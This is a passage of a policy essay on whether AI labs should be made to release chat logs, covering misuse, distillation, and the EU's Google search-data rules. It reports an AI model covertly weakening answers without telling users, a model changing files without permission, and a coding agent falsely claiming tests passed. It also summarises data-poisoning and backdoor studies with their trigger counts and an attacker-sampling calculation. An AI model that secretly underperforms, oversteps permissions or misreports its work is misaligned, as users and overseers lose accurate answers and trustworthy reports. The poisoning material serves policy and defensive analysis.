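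A lab could hold back conversations in which its model complied with a harmful request, at least until it had fixed the weakness. Anthropic did something similar when it gave outside researchers summaries of groups of Claude conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company described what misusers had attempted but not how they got round its safeguards, and it redacted or removed less than 4% of the summaries in each study.

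Raw text is harder to filter at scale. When the *sharetrawl* maintainers rechecked 2,000 conversations that their first screen had passed as harmless, a stronger model flagged one. At that rate, the stronger model would flag about 50,000 of every 100 million passed conversations.

### Harmful instructions in the replies

Someone who copies a harmful answer from a published file doesn't need to get past any safeguards, and the lab can't see their search or close their account. *sharetrawl* labels 483 conversations as being about cyberattacks and 326 as being about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The labels don't show how many replies contained working instructions.

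Figures on "toxic" replies are even less informative. *ShareChat* (2025), an earlier collection of shared chats, found toxic replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations, depending on the detector. One of its two detectors looks for insults, obscenity and threats, so it could miss a polite explanation of how to poison someone.

For most harmful subjects, an open release would probably give misusers little they couldn't already get. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a set of one million chats with various models, found that open models without safety measures produced flagged content more often than proprietary ones. A misuser can run an open model privately and ask it anything. The main danger therefore comes from answers that only the best models can give, and only the lab can check how many such answers its logs contain.

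The best safeguard is to leave out the replies, or at least those to requests labelled as harmful. Developers can generate new replies cheaply, so this would take little away from training. Removing whole conversations would take away more. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public version of a newer WildChat collection leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total. Anyone who wants the full version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, must explain why they need the toxic part, and "for research purposes" is not enough.

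*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, found that erotic, explicit and toxic content was still prevalent in the WildChat dataset even though the dataset's creators had tried to reduce it.

### How people confide and are persuaded

Nicholas points out that people use chatbots for medical advice, therapy and sexual pleasure. Their conversations can show which replies won their trust, calmed them or changed their minds. A scammer could use those replies to write more convincing scripts, and a company could use them to train a companion app to keep lonely people talking. Neither would need anyone's name, so anonymisation would do little to stop them.

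This danger is mostly conjecture. Nicholas's discussion of the risks gives no example of a scam or manipulative product built from chat logs, though it does cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through an academic's app, as a warning about giving researchers too much access. But that firm had data about identifiable people, and it is still disputed whether its methods changed how anyone voted.

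The closest experimental evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues, whose therapy chatbot learned to exploit simulated users by experimenting on them. Nobody can experiment on the people in published conversations. Companies that run companion apps can already study their own users, so a release would help newcomers most, and would show them a much wider range of people.

Filters work poorly against this misuse because the sensitive conversations are often the ones safety researchers need. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* argues for public chat data partly because story generation may be addictive and the evidence is otherwise "locked inside for-profit companies". A company that wanted to make its stories more addictive could learn from the same conversations. Removing the links between one person's chats would at least hide how trust builds over weeks.

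Access rules are more promising. The *sharetrawl* maintainers manually approve each applicant and forbid users to infer sensitive facts about people or share the data. Nicholas warns that bad-faith actors could pose as researchers. Rival developers would be even harder to screen, because a company that wants to make its chatbot more engaging can truthfully say it is improving its product.

### Planted conversations

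Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change a model's behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase or situation triggers it. If a law required a lab to publish its chats, an attacker could try to plant such examples by talking to the lab's chatbot, and the victims would be other developers and their users.

An attacker might need few examples to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, even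 when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding more honest conversations to a release may therefore not reduce the danger.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether they would survive realistic post-training. Later results are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train a small model, then used only clean data to turn it into an agent. The agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, and on 10.5% with another. The poison was about 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though the attack sometimes worked with much less.

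In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect when they tried to make models favour one company over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised their largest model's preference for the company by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points.

Chat logs pose a particular risk because one release could supply both replies to imitate and ratings to turn into preference data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), preference training on clean data almost eliminated a backdoor planted in the imitation stage. Poisoning both stages restored the backdoor, even in a set-up where poisoning either stage alone had little effect.

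An attacker who chats with a lab's model controls only the prompts and ratings, because the model writes the replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can be enough to change how a model trained on the data behaves. After training on 100 planted examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, a 7B model chose false financial news 73% of the time in a multiple-choice test, up from 34% without the planted examples. It rarely repeated false facts in open-ended answers unless the researchers planted far more examples. Insecure code spread more easily. When 10% of 2,000 training examples were planted, the model wrote the planted security flaw into 60% of its open-ended coding answers.

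Filters may miss well-disguised poisoned data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) gave models a hidden bias in favour of targets such as the United Kingdom by training them on text that seemed to teach only short answers. None of the 11 filters and other data defences they tested reliably stopped this. The bias also passed between unrelated models, which had not happened with subliminal learning. But the strength of the effect depended on how much of the data was poisoned, and most of their datasets were entirely poisoned. One attacker would struggle to supply that much of a frontier lab's release.

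All these researchers poisoned models that they were training themselves, so none of the results is evidence of a real attack through published chats.

### What sampling and review do to an attacker's chances

Suppose an attacker needs n planted conversations to reach a developer's training set. They must plant about

n / (s × r × t),

where s is the share of the lab's conversations that it releases, r is the share of planted ones that pass review, and t is the share of the release that the developer trains on. With n set at 100, as in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, the attacker would need the following numbers.

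| Release | Conversations to plant |
|---|---|
| Every conversation, with no review, and the developer trains on all of them | 100 |
| A random 0.1% of conversations | 100,000 |
| The same, with a review that catches 90% of planted ones | 1 million |
| The same, and the developer trains on a random 2% of the release | 50 million |

The shares are invented, but they show that a small random sample protects developers much better than a full release. Anthropic considered a related attack on its research summaries and judged it possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It announces the sampling period only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act. Its summaries also leave out small groups of conversations, but a raw release would publish a planted conversation in full.

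The protection weakens if the lab doesn't sample at random. Suppose it has a billion conversations, ten million of them rated by users, and it releases one million of the rated ones. If an attacker rates every reply, each planted conversation would have a one-in-ten chance of being released, so planting 1,000 could get about 100 into the release. Choosing conversations for their ratings or harmful-use labels makes a release more useful for alignment but also easier to poison.

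A lab should also limit how many conversations it takes from each account and remove near-copies. In the newer WildChat collection, a filter for repeated wording removed 768,835 of 1,016,665 English conversations. There is no sign that these were attacks, but they show that repetitive messages can fill much of an open dataset. The lab would have to apply the account limit itself, because other developers couldn't do it once the user IDs were deleted. It might not check very carefully if the law required it to help its rivals.

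Attackers can already plant text on the web. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts through website comments would reach a typical training set, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Releasing conversations would also give attackers a way to plant text in post-training data, which developers usually choose privately, as Hu and colleagues note.

### What defenders gain

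The same records can help smaller developers find and fix weaknesses they would otherwise miss. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, frontier developers have kept their safety training data private even when they released their models. The researchers used about 16,850 harmful requests from public chats as a guide for creating a large artificial safety dataset. They trained a 7B model on 200,000 of its examples and a general mix of instructions. This model complied with 3.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a test of harmful behaviour, compared with 20.8% for a model trained on a standard public mix. The model trained on the safety data also did slightly better on two tests of general helpfulness.

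Without harmless examples, the model refused 54.4% of innocent requests that resembled attacks, compared with 1.6% with them. A developer that received only the conversations a lab had labelled harmful might therefore make its model refuse too many innocent requests.

Real chats also improve moderation software. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023) turned conversations from a public demo of Vicuna into a test for such software.

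These benefits came from a fairly small number of chats that were already public. Defending against newer attacks requires newer examples, which a frontier lab could supply. But defenders can apply for access and accept conditions, so open release mainly helps people who would fail the checks or want to hide what they are doing.

### The comparison with software flaws

People who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish the details. Publication warns users and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Hillel and colleagues did part of this when they contacted major AI companies about their attack. A lab that had to publish its logs could also fix its own model before releasing them.

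Jailbreaks are often harder to fix than software bugs. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines and test the result, but after a developer trains a model to refuse one request, a reworded version may still work. The same request may also work on other companies' models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* tested 50 jailbreak conversations on several models and found that success rates varied widely, with open models that had no safety training the most vulnerable. A lab would therefore have to warn every developer with a vulnerable model, and even then nobody could update the copies of open models that people had already downloaded.

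A release could also expose thousands of problems that nobody has reviewed, whereas a flaw report describes one. Some misuse doesn't depend on a flaw in a model, so no developer can issue a fix for it. For example, a scammer could learn from published chats how to win a lonely person's trust.

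## How a release would change competition between developers

Anyone could download an open release, including the lab's competitors. Huang and Siddarth, who came closest to proposing a compulsory release, count this as a benefit because it would weaken established firms' position. Nicholas reports that labs worry competitors could use a model's outputs to recreate the product for much less money. Both views assume that a lab's conversations are a large part of its lead.

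### Whether more users lead to better models

The usual argument is that a small head start could become permanent, because a popular chatbot collects more conversations, the lab uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users.

How strong this loop is depends on two numbers. Let a be the percentage by which a model improves when the lab has 1% more conversations, and b the percentage by which its users increase when the model improves by 1%. An extra 1% of users then brings in another ab%, who bring in more, and so on, so the original gain is multiplied by

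1 / (1 − ab).

A 10% head start in users grows to about 11% if ab is 0.1, and to 50% if ab is 0.8. If ab is 1 or more, the lead keeps growing until the lab runs out of people to attract.

The experiments with Chatbot Arena data are the best evidence that the effect on competition could be large. However, the data mainly helped models answer questions from the same site. That improvement is commercially valuable if the people asking are the lab's customers, but it does little for the model's underlying ability.

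Developers can also replace much of the user data with other sources. *WildTeaming at Scale* built a large artificial dataset from a fairly small number of real requests, and Jin and colleagues got their biggest improvement from reinforcement learning on a model's own replies. Paid experts can supply correct answers to users' questions, which most users can't. A lab's first hundred thousand conversations are therefore probably far more useful to it than its second billion.

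Recent competition between labs also suggests that the loop from more users to better models is fairly weak. ChatGPT dominates the US market, and Anthropic began training on consumers' chats by default only in 2025. Yet *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, as finding that Anthropic's new model beat nearly every other public model by a wide margin. So a developer doesn't need the most conversations to build a leading model, though this doesn't show that conversations are worthless, because Anthropic had plenty of other users to learn from.

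More users bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and experts a lab needs to improve its models and attract still more users. Labs can also show two versions of a model to different users and see which does better. Releasing old conversations would give rivals neither the revenue nor the live users, so a leading lab would keep much of its advantage.

### How distillation works

A release could still help rivals a great deal if it included the model's replies. Distillation usually takes four steps.

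1. The developer chooses a skill, such as fixing bugs, and writes or collects many prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. It may also ask the teacher to explain its reasoning.
3. It discards bad replies, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to make each token of the remaining replies more likely.

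In the last step, training reduces the sum of −ln P(token) over all the tokens, where P is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. If the student assigns that token a 20% chance, the token adds 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the chance to 60%, the token adds 0.51.

When a lab distils its own model into a new one, it can train the new model on the probabilities the original gave to the words it didn't choose, as well as on the words it chose. A conversation log has only the chosen words, so the new model learns less from each reply. Developers also can't use a log to get answers to new questions or to grade the new model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

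Distillation is a normal technique that labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. But the leading US labs' terms generally forbid customers from using replies to build competing models. An open release would let rivals get such replies without opening an account, accepting those terms, paying to generate the replies or risking a ban.

A release would be less convenient than direct access in one respect, because the prompts would cover whatever users asked. A company that wanted a better coding agent would have to filter out conversations about recipes and cover letters. Software could do that easily, though, and a file of a billion conversations would contain plenty of useful coding examples.

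### The accusations against Chinese developers

US labs have spent much of 2026 trying to stop rivals from collecting conversations with their models. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It made further accusations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the new total at nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, with Alibaba responsible for about three-quarters of the exchanges. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Alibaba campaign sought the step-by-step reasoning of two Claude Opus models.

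| Accused developer | Month of accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

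The US government has since made similar claims. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that these four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also say that distillation makes building a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the US accusations unfounded, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond. TechInformed, a technology news site, had also found no public reply from the three companies accused in February. China's Commerce Ministry answered an earlier claim that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling US models. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated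 the answer as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In it, the ministry says the US has no evidence and applies a double standard, since many US companies distil Chinese models. It also points out that Chinese models have come out very soon after the US models they supposedly copied.

Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a campaign to copy its models, and that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a developer could copy a new model during the final stages of training its own.

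Anthropic bases its claims on internet addresses, account metadata and tips from other companies, which outsiders can't easily check. It also has a commercial interest in stronger protection. Still, large-scale collection probably happened, because the three agencies agree and the allegations are detailed. How much the collection contributed to Chinese models is far less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure the collection's role in China's wider AI sector.

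ClawBeat's summary lists buying users' transcripts from resellers among the alleged distillation methods, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this trade as harder to stop than direct attacks. If developers are buying these transcripts, they presumably find ordinary users' conversations valuable. The quantities are also small compared with what a lab holds. A release of one million conversations would contain at least six times as many exchanges as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of collecting, though DeepSeek chose its prompts for distillation.

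US law currently does little to stop unauthorised distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that export controls don't cover it and that Anthropic has asked the government for help. A law forcing a US lab to publish its models' replies would instead make distillation easier.

### What Anthropic reversed in June 2026

Anthropic has also tried to limit how much its models help other people build AI. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the model's safety document that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling users. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

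Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologised within about a day. It dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction, though some headlines described this as a reversal. The company announced that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead (reproduced in Willison 2026, a programmer's blog). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

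The critics' arguments overlap with the case for sharing data. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy bolstered those who believe labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. A lab that decides for itself which data is too dangerous to share would face the same suspicion, which would sometimes be justified. But a company that restricts help with AI development even for paying customers is unlikely to give rivals its conversations voluntarily.

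### Why alignment data is also product data

Data that makes other developers' models safer often makes them better products too, which gives labs more reason to object to a release. Suppose a coding agent claims that its tests passed when it never ran them. A conversation in which the user catches this could help another developer train a more honest agent. It would also help that developer sell more subscriptions, because programmers don't want an agent that lies about its tests.

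Past research gives little reason to expect that released conversations would improve models' alignment without also making them more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as an alignment method, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Even the safety data from *WildTeaming at Scale* made a model slightly more helpful.

Some data would make a model safer with almost no commercial benefit, such as conversations that teach it to refuse requests for a nerve agent. But teaching it to give better medical advice would make it both safer and more useful, and so would fixing most of the failures that ordinary users notice.

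"Alignment" can also mean making a model do whatever its developer intends. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer people away from those subjects. By DeepSeek's standards, this was alignment data, so a rule that allowed recipients to use conversations only "for alignment" would permit this kind of training unless the law specified whose intentions counted.

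### What a partial release would lose

A lab could publish users' prompts and withhold its model's replies. That would prevent direct imitation, but rivals could still benefit from the prompts. According to Anthropic, the distillers wanted either good replies or large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning, and prompts can supply the tasks. A rival could also send the prompts to another company's model and train on the answers. Withholding the replies would make the release considerably less useful for alignment, because other developers couldn't see what the lab's model had done wrong. Users' later messages would often make no sense without the replies, and their corrections would lose most of their value. Prompts alone would still work well for testing.

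Publishing only failures and refusals would keep more of what safety researchers want. It would give imitators little to copy, since most of the replies would be wrong or unhelpful. But a competitor could use a lab's failures, and the user complaints attached to them, to learn what its customers dislike and decide which features to build next. Developers who trained on the refusals would need harmless examples from elsewhere, or their models might refuse too much. Testers couldn't work out how common a failure was without knowing how many conversations had gone well. The lab would also decide what counts as a failure, and it would have a strong incentive to define the term narrowly.

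A delay of a year or more looks better. Rivals care a lot about having the newest replies, as MiniMax's alleged switch to a new model within a day suggests, and training on old replies can make a newer model worse. Old prompts stay more useful for testing, as WildChat shows. The main losses from a delay would be recent jailbreaks and examples of new kinds of agent work. Smaller developers with weak models could still learn from year-old replies, which favours a delay if the aim is to help them rather than the lab's closest competitors.

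Delaying the release would not protect users' privacy, and recipients could use the data to improve their products whatever form the release took. Releasing year-old prompts, labelled with the failures they caused, would probably offer the best trade-off between alignment value and commercial protection. It would still be a compromise, because nobody outside the lab could read the failed responses that the labels describe.

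### How the lab might respond

A lab that has to publish its data has less reason to collect it. Let V be the yearly value of some data to the lab, C the cost of collecting it, and L the profit the lab loses because rivals get it too. The lab gains from collecting the data only if

V − L > C.

Suppose a programme for collecting and labelling feedback costs $10 million a year and is worth $30 million to the lab. If publishing the data lets rivals take $25 million of business, the lab loses $5 million by running the programme and would do better to close it. The figures are invented, but the problem applies to any data that costs money to produce.

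A duty to release conversations would discourage labs most from producing ratings and harmful-use labels, which cost money to gather and check and are the fields alignment researchers need most. It would have less effect on the collection of raw text. As supporters can point out, a lab has to process conversations to answer users, so collecting them costs almost nothing extra, and it needs recent records to investigate abuse and show people their chat history.

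A lab could also delete conversations sooner. Anthropic already deletes them after 30 days for users who opt out of training, so short retention is practical. Many users might welcome it. A law requiring labs to keep every conversation would protect the supply of data but make privacy worse.

Labs could also use exemptions to avoid the duty. If it covered only consumer chats, a lab could offer cheap "professional" accounts to ordinary people, or encourage them to use Claude or ChatGPT through other companies' apps. A threshold based on the total number of conversations across all products would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover business customers' documents, and those customers would oppose it.

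Paying the lab would solve part of the problem. In the example above, any payment over $5 million a year would make the feedback programme worth keeping. Paying for labels and anonymisation is fairly simple because the costs are visible. Compensating the lab for lost business is harder, since it would have to prove what rivals did with the data and would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses. EU rules on Google's search data address a similar problem partly through conditions on price and use.

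Users wrote half of every conversation, which is a reason to let them decide who gets their words but gives rival companies no claim of their own. Another common reply is that the lab therefore has no right to keep the conversations to itself. This has some force against a lab that treats its logs purely as its own creation, but it applies only weakly to the model's replies, which the lab paid to produce and which are the most useful part for distillation. Whether trade-secret law protects those replies is a separate question.

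Developers that can download good data for free would probably spend less on collecting their own. This would save money where firms would otherwise duplicate each other's work, but it could also give many models the same weaknesses, because they would all be trained on data that reflects one lab's users and mistakes. Small developers that could never have afforded such data would have no spending to cut.

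### Who would gain

Large rivals would be able to use the most data because they have the chips and staff to search billions of conversations, generate new replies and test the results. Anthropic argues that even illicit distillation requires advanced chips at scale, and the same would be true of distillation from a legal release. Large rivals also have many conversations of their own, so the released prompts would add less to what they know. If the requirement applied to only one lab, its nearest competitor would receive that lab's data without having to release its own. Applying it to every lab above a certain size would be fairer.

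A small company would gain more from each conversation than a large rival would, because it has few of its own. It could also manage with a sample, as most published experiments did. Academics would benefit mainly from studying how models fail and testing new models, and they seldom need replies from the latest model. Both groups could do much of this work with a much smaller file than a large rival would want.

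Developers abroad could download an open release as easily as anyone else. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the release would weaken that restriction. Some of the benefit would return to the United States, because US companies build on Chinese open models. The Commerce Ministry statement that CSET translated cites nearly 200 US startups that asked Washington not to cut off their access to those models.

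The developers with the weakest safety practices probably would not use the data for alignment. Free conversations would remove one cost of making a model safer, but the developer would still have to pay staff, run tests, delay launches and sometimes refuse what customers want. A company that neglects safety because other people bear the harm would still have that reason. Anthropic expects models built through illicit distillation to lose the original's safeguards, though it gives no measurements. Lim and Neo found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often changed files without permission, which fits that prediction, but the behaviour could have many other causes, and Moonshot's alleged use of Claude is disputed.

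The developers most likely to use the data to make their models safer are those who already want to improve them but lack examples of what goes wrong. They would have little reason to refuse conditions on how they used the data. A company that only wanted to copy a better product, however, would have good reason to prefer a file that anyone could download.

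## A working precedent: Google's search data and rival AI services

The European Union already requires Google to share data about people's searches with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on the largest online platforms. The data covers what people searched for, which results Google showed them and in what order, and what they clicked. Google must anonymise any personal data about its users and offer the dataset on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

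The aim is to protect competition, not to improve safety. The European Commission, which enforces the law, explains its reasons in a public summary, *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company). Google has more than 90% of the European search market, and it uses the data from those searches to improve its results, which helps it keep its position. The Commission wants AI chatbots that search the web to receive the data too, so that Google's lead in search doesn't give its own chatbots an advantage.

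### Google's first offer

Google had to comply from March 7, 2024, and began offering a dataset the day before. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site that reviewed most of the Commission's 300-page decision, each row of the dataset gave a query, the country, the device type, and how often people saw and clicked a result. Google released the data quarterly, and it was on average four and a half months old when a buyer received it. A full quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue.

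To protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Together with a second threshold for results, this removed 90% to 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches. The figures differ because many people type the same popular queries. Suppose 650 people search for "weather" and 350 others each type something different. A rule against rare queries removes 350 of the 351 unique queries, or 99.7%, but only 35% of the searches.

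Google's rivals mostly wanted data on rare queries. In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Ted, a privacy consultant the Commission paid for advice, explains that any search engine can answer "capital of switzerland", but competitors struggle with unusual and ambiguous questions because they see them too rarely to learn from them. Google's offer attracted one licensee, which took only a small sample.

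Google had a real privacy problem, as the AOL case shows. But a company that loses business when its data is useful to rivals also has a reason to delete too much of it. If a law required a frontier lab to anonymise its conversations but let the lab choose the method, other developers might receive almost nothing.

After two years of talks, the Commission opened a formal procedure in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, and adopted its decision on July 16. As the European Commission (2026) explains in a press release, this kind of procedure clarifies an existing duty and can't lead to a fine.

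Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and so have no right to the data. According to PPC Land, the Commission replied that a chatbot which looks things up online has a search component that crawls, indexes and ranks web pages much as any search engine does. The Commission also ordered Google to include data from AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google's search engine, but left Gemini, Google's chatbot, for later talks.

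### How the decision anonymises a search

Google must put each day's searches through five steps.

1. **Remove identifiers.** Google deletes account names, internet addresses, device numbers and exact times, but keeps the day. It also deletes details such as screen measurements, which could reveal that two searches came from the same device.
2. **Remove searches with rare terms.** Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and treats each as one term. It splits the rest of the query into words. Google drops the search unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each term in a 13-month period.
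3. **Remove long searches.** Google drops any query that isn't shorter than a limit set for each language, at the length below which 95% of unique queries fall. For English, Ted puts the limit somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. **Check the size of the group.** Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day from the same region, in the same language and on the same type of device. If there are fewer, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it drops the search.
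5. **Link a few related searches.** Google may connect up to three consecutive queries from one person if the person clicked a suggestion such as "Did you mean", or typed a new query that contains the previous one.

The first step does the most to prevent a repeat of the AOL case because it breaks up each person's search history, and the fourth makes the pieces hard to reassemble. The European Commission states that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

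The second step is the biggest change from Google's method. Google required 30 people to have typed the whole query, while the Commission requires more than 50 people to have used each part of it. A new combination of familiar words therefore passes. PPC Land reports that the new test removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries, and that doubling the threshold to 100 users would raise that share by less than ten percentage points.

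In May 2026, Google proposed an alternative that would use a language model to replace each rare query with the most similar common one. In the decision's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" becomes "dundrum to red cow", which loses the mode of travel. The software still rated the two as 97% similar. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months, so rivals would learn little about how people phrase unusual requests.

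The Commission interprets the law as requiring anonymisation to protect only the person who searched. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name can stay in the data as long as nobody can tell who typed it. The shared file therefore still contains personal data about other people, and EU privacy law applies to every company that receives it.

### Who gets the data, and on what terms

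A recipient must run a search service in the EU with at least 50,000 monthly users there. It must also have done so for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security or privacy risk. Companies that want to take the data outside Europe must show that it will have equivalent protection there.

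*The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, an essay on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, says Google should not judge whether a foreign state controls an applicant, since governments normally make such judgements with the help of intelligence. It also warns that the financial tests will exclude good companies with little money.

Recipients must sign a contract that requires them to keep the data in a separate computing environment, where nobody can combine it with other data, and to delete each batch after 13 months. They can't pass the data on, try to identify anyone, or try to work out which searches came from the same person. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive anything, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a breach.

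Under the contract, a chatbot company may use the data to improve how its product finds and ranks web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers. A company that trains a ranking or retrieval model on the data must check before launch that the model doesn't repeat searches in a way that could expose someone.

Google may charge for preparing, storing and delivering the data, plus a return no higher than its own average cost of capital. It may add a margin when it sells to very large companies, or if it shows that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it. Small and medium-sized buyers never pay this margin. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value, and the pricing models it tried produced totals of up to $20–25 billion.

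The price therefore doesn't compensate Google for customers it loses to better-informed rivals. The Wolters Kluwer essay points out that Google gains by delaying the data or making it less useful, because the competition matters to Google and the fees are trivial. A lab forced to share conversations at cost would have the same incentive. The Commission responds by leaving Google little discretion, which is partly why the decision is so long.

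### The dispute over the two-hour test

The Commission published a draft of the rules in April 2026. Soon afterwards, Google said its security team had defeated the draft's anonymisation measures. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a leading privacy researcher at Google, told Reuters that the team "managed to re-identify users in less than two hours", according to The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*. Google added that it had matched some people to sensitive details such as a pregnancy.

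According to PPC Land's account of the decision, the Commission disputes what this proves. Google's team had 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power. It spent at least two months on one week of Irish searches, though it says the successful attack took under two hours. The team also worked without the contract's safeguards, so nobody was logging what the attackers did or stopping them from using other data.

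The Commission's main objection is that Google looked for the worst cases. The decision tolerates some risk after the technical steps and relies on contracts and audits to control what is left. The remaining risk is too high if an attacker can do any of three things:

- choose a particular person and have a good chance of finding some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a random search and have a good chance of finding out who made it, again with high certainty
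- identify large numbers of people with high certainty by fairly simple methods

The Commission found that none of Google's examples met any of these tests. Google had chosen unusual queries, and Ted adds that it largely didn't check whether its identifications were right. In a week of searches from across Europe, Google found about 2,400 with both a name and an exact address, before applying the rule on rare terms. The Commission considers that extremely few, and some of the addresses could have been doctors' offices or other businesses.

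This standard still leaves some people identifiable. If one search in ten million identified its author, a file of ten billion searches would expose 1,000 people. The Commission can defend that risk when a limited number of audited companies hold the file, but the file would be much more dangerous if anyone could download it.

The Commission's own experts tested whether an attacker could work out which searches came from the same person. In one experiment, a language model grouped searches that seemed to belong together, and the experts read the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many groups mixed up different people's searches, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. But with only five groups, the experts would have had a 13% chance of finding none that identified someone even if a third of such groups could (two-thirds to the fifth power). The result is somewhat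 more reassuring because they picked the groups that looked most dangerous.

A second experiment measured how often an attacker would link searches correctly. The success rate was as low as 10% for searches on a similar topic in a group of 1,000 queries, and close to that of a random guess for searches on different topics. Nearly identical searches were much easier to link. The experts' report put the success rate for these at 20% in a group of 5,000, but Google noticed that the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called the 20% figure a clerical error, and argues that linking unrelated searches matters more because that is how an attacker builds a profile of someone.

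Google also objected that the experts concentrated on searches in English and on linking searches from the same day. Ted helped design the method as well as test it, so these tests weren't independent either. Google's attacks still led the Commission to raise the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000, use larger regions and remove the web addresses of advertisements. The two-hour claim concerns the April draft, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone could break the final version.

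Outside commentators disagreed about the draft. The privacy researcher Olejnik called its filters "simply not enough" and objected to relying on how recipients intend to use the data. MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* also questioned how far such rules of thumb can protect people. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* defended the method, arguing that a query can be unique without revealing who typed it. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the privacy think tank CIPL, supported sharing the data but called for a single EU standard of anonymisation.

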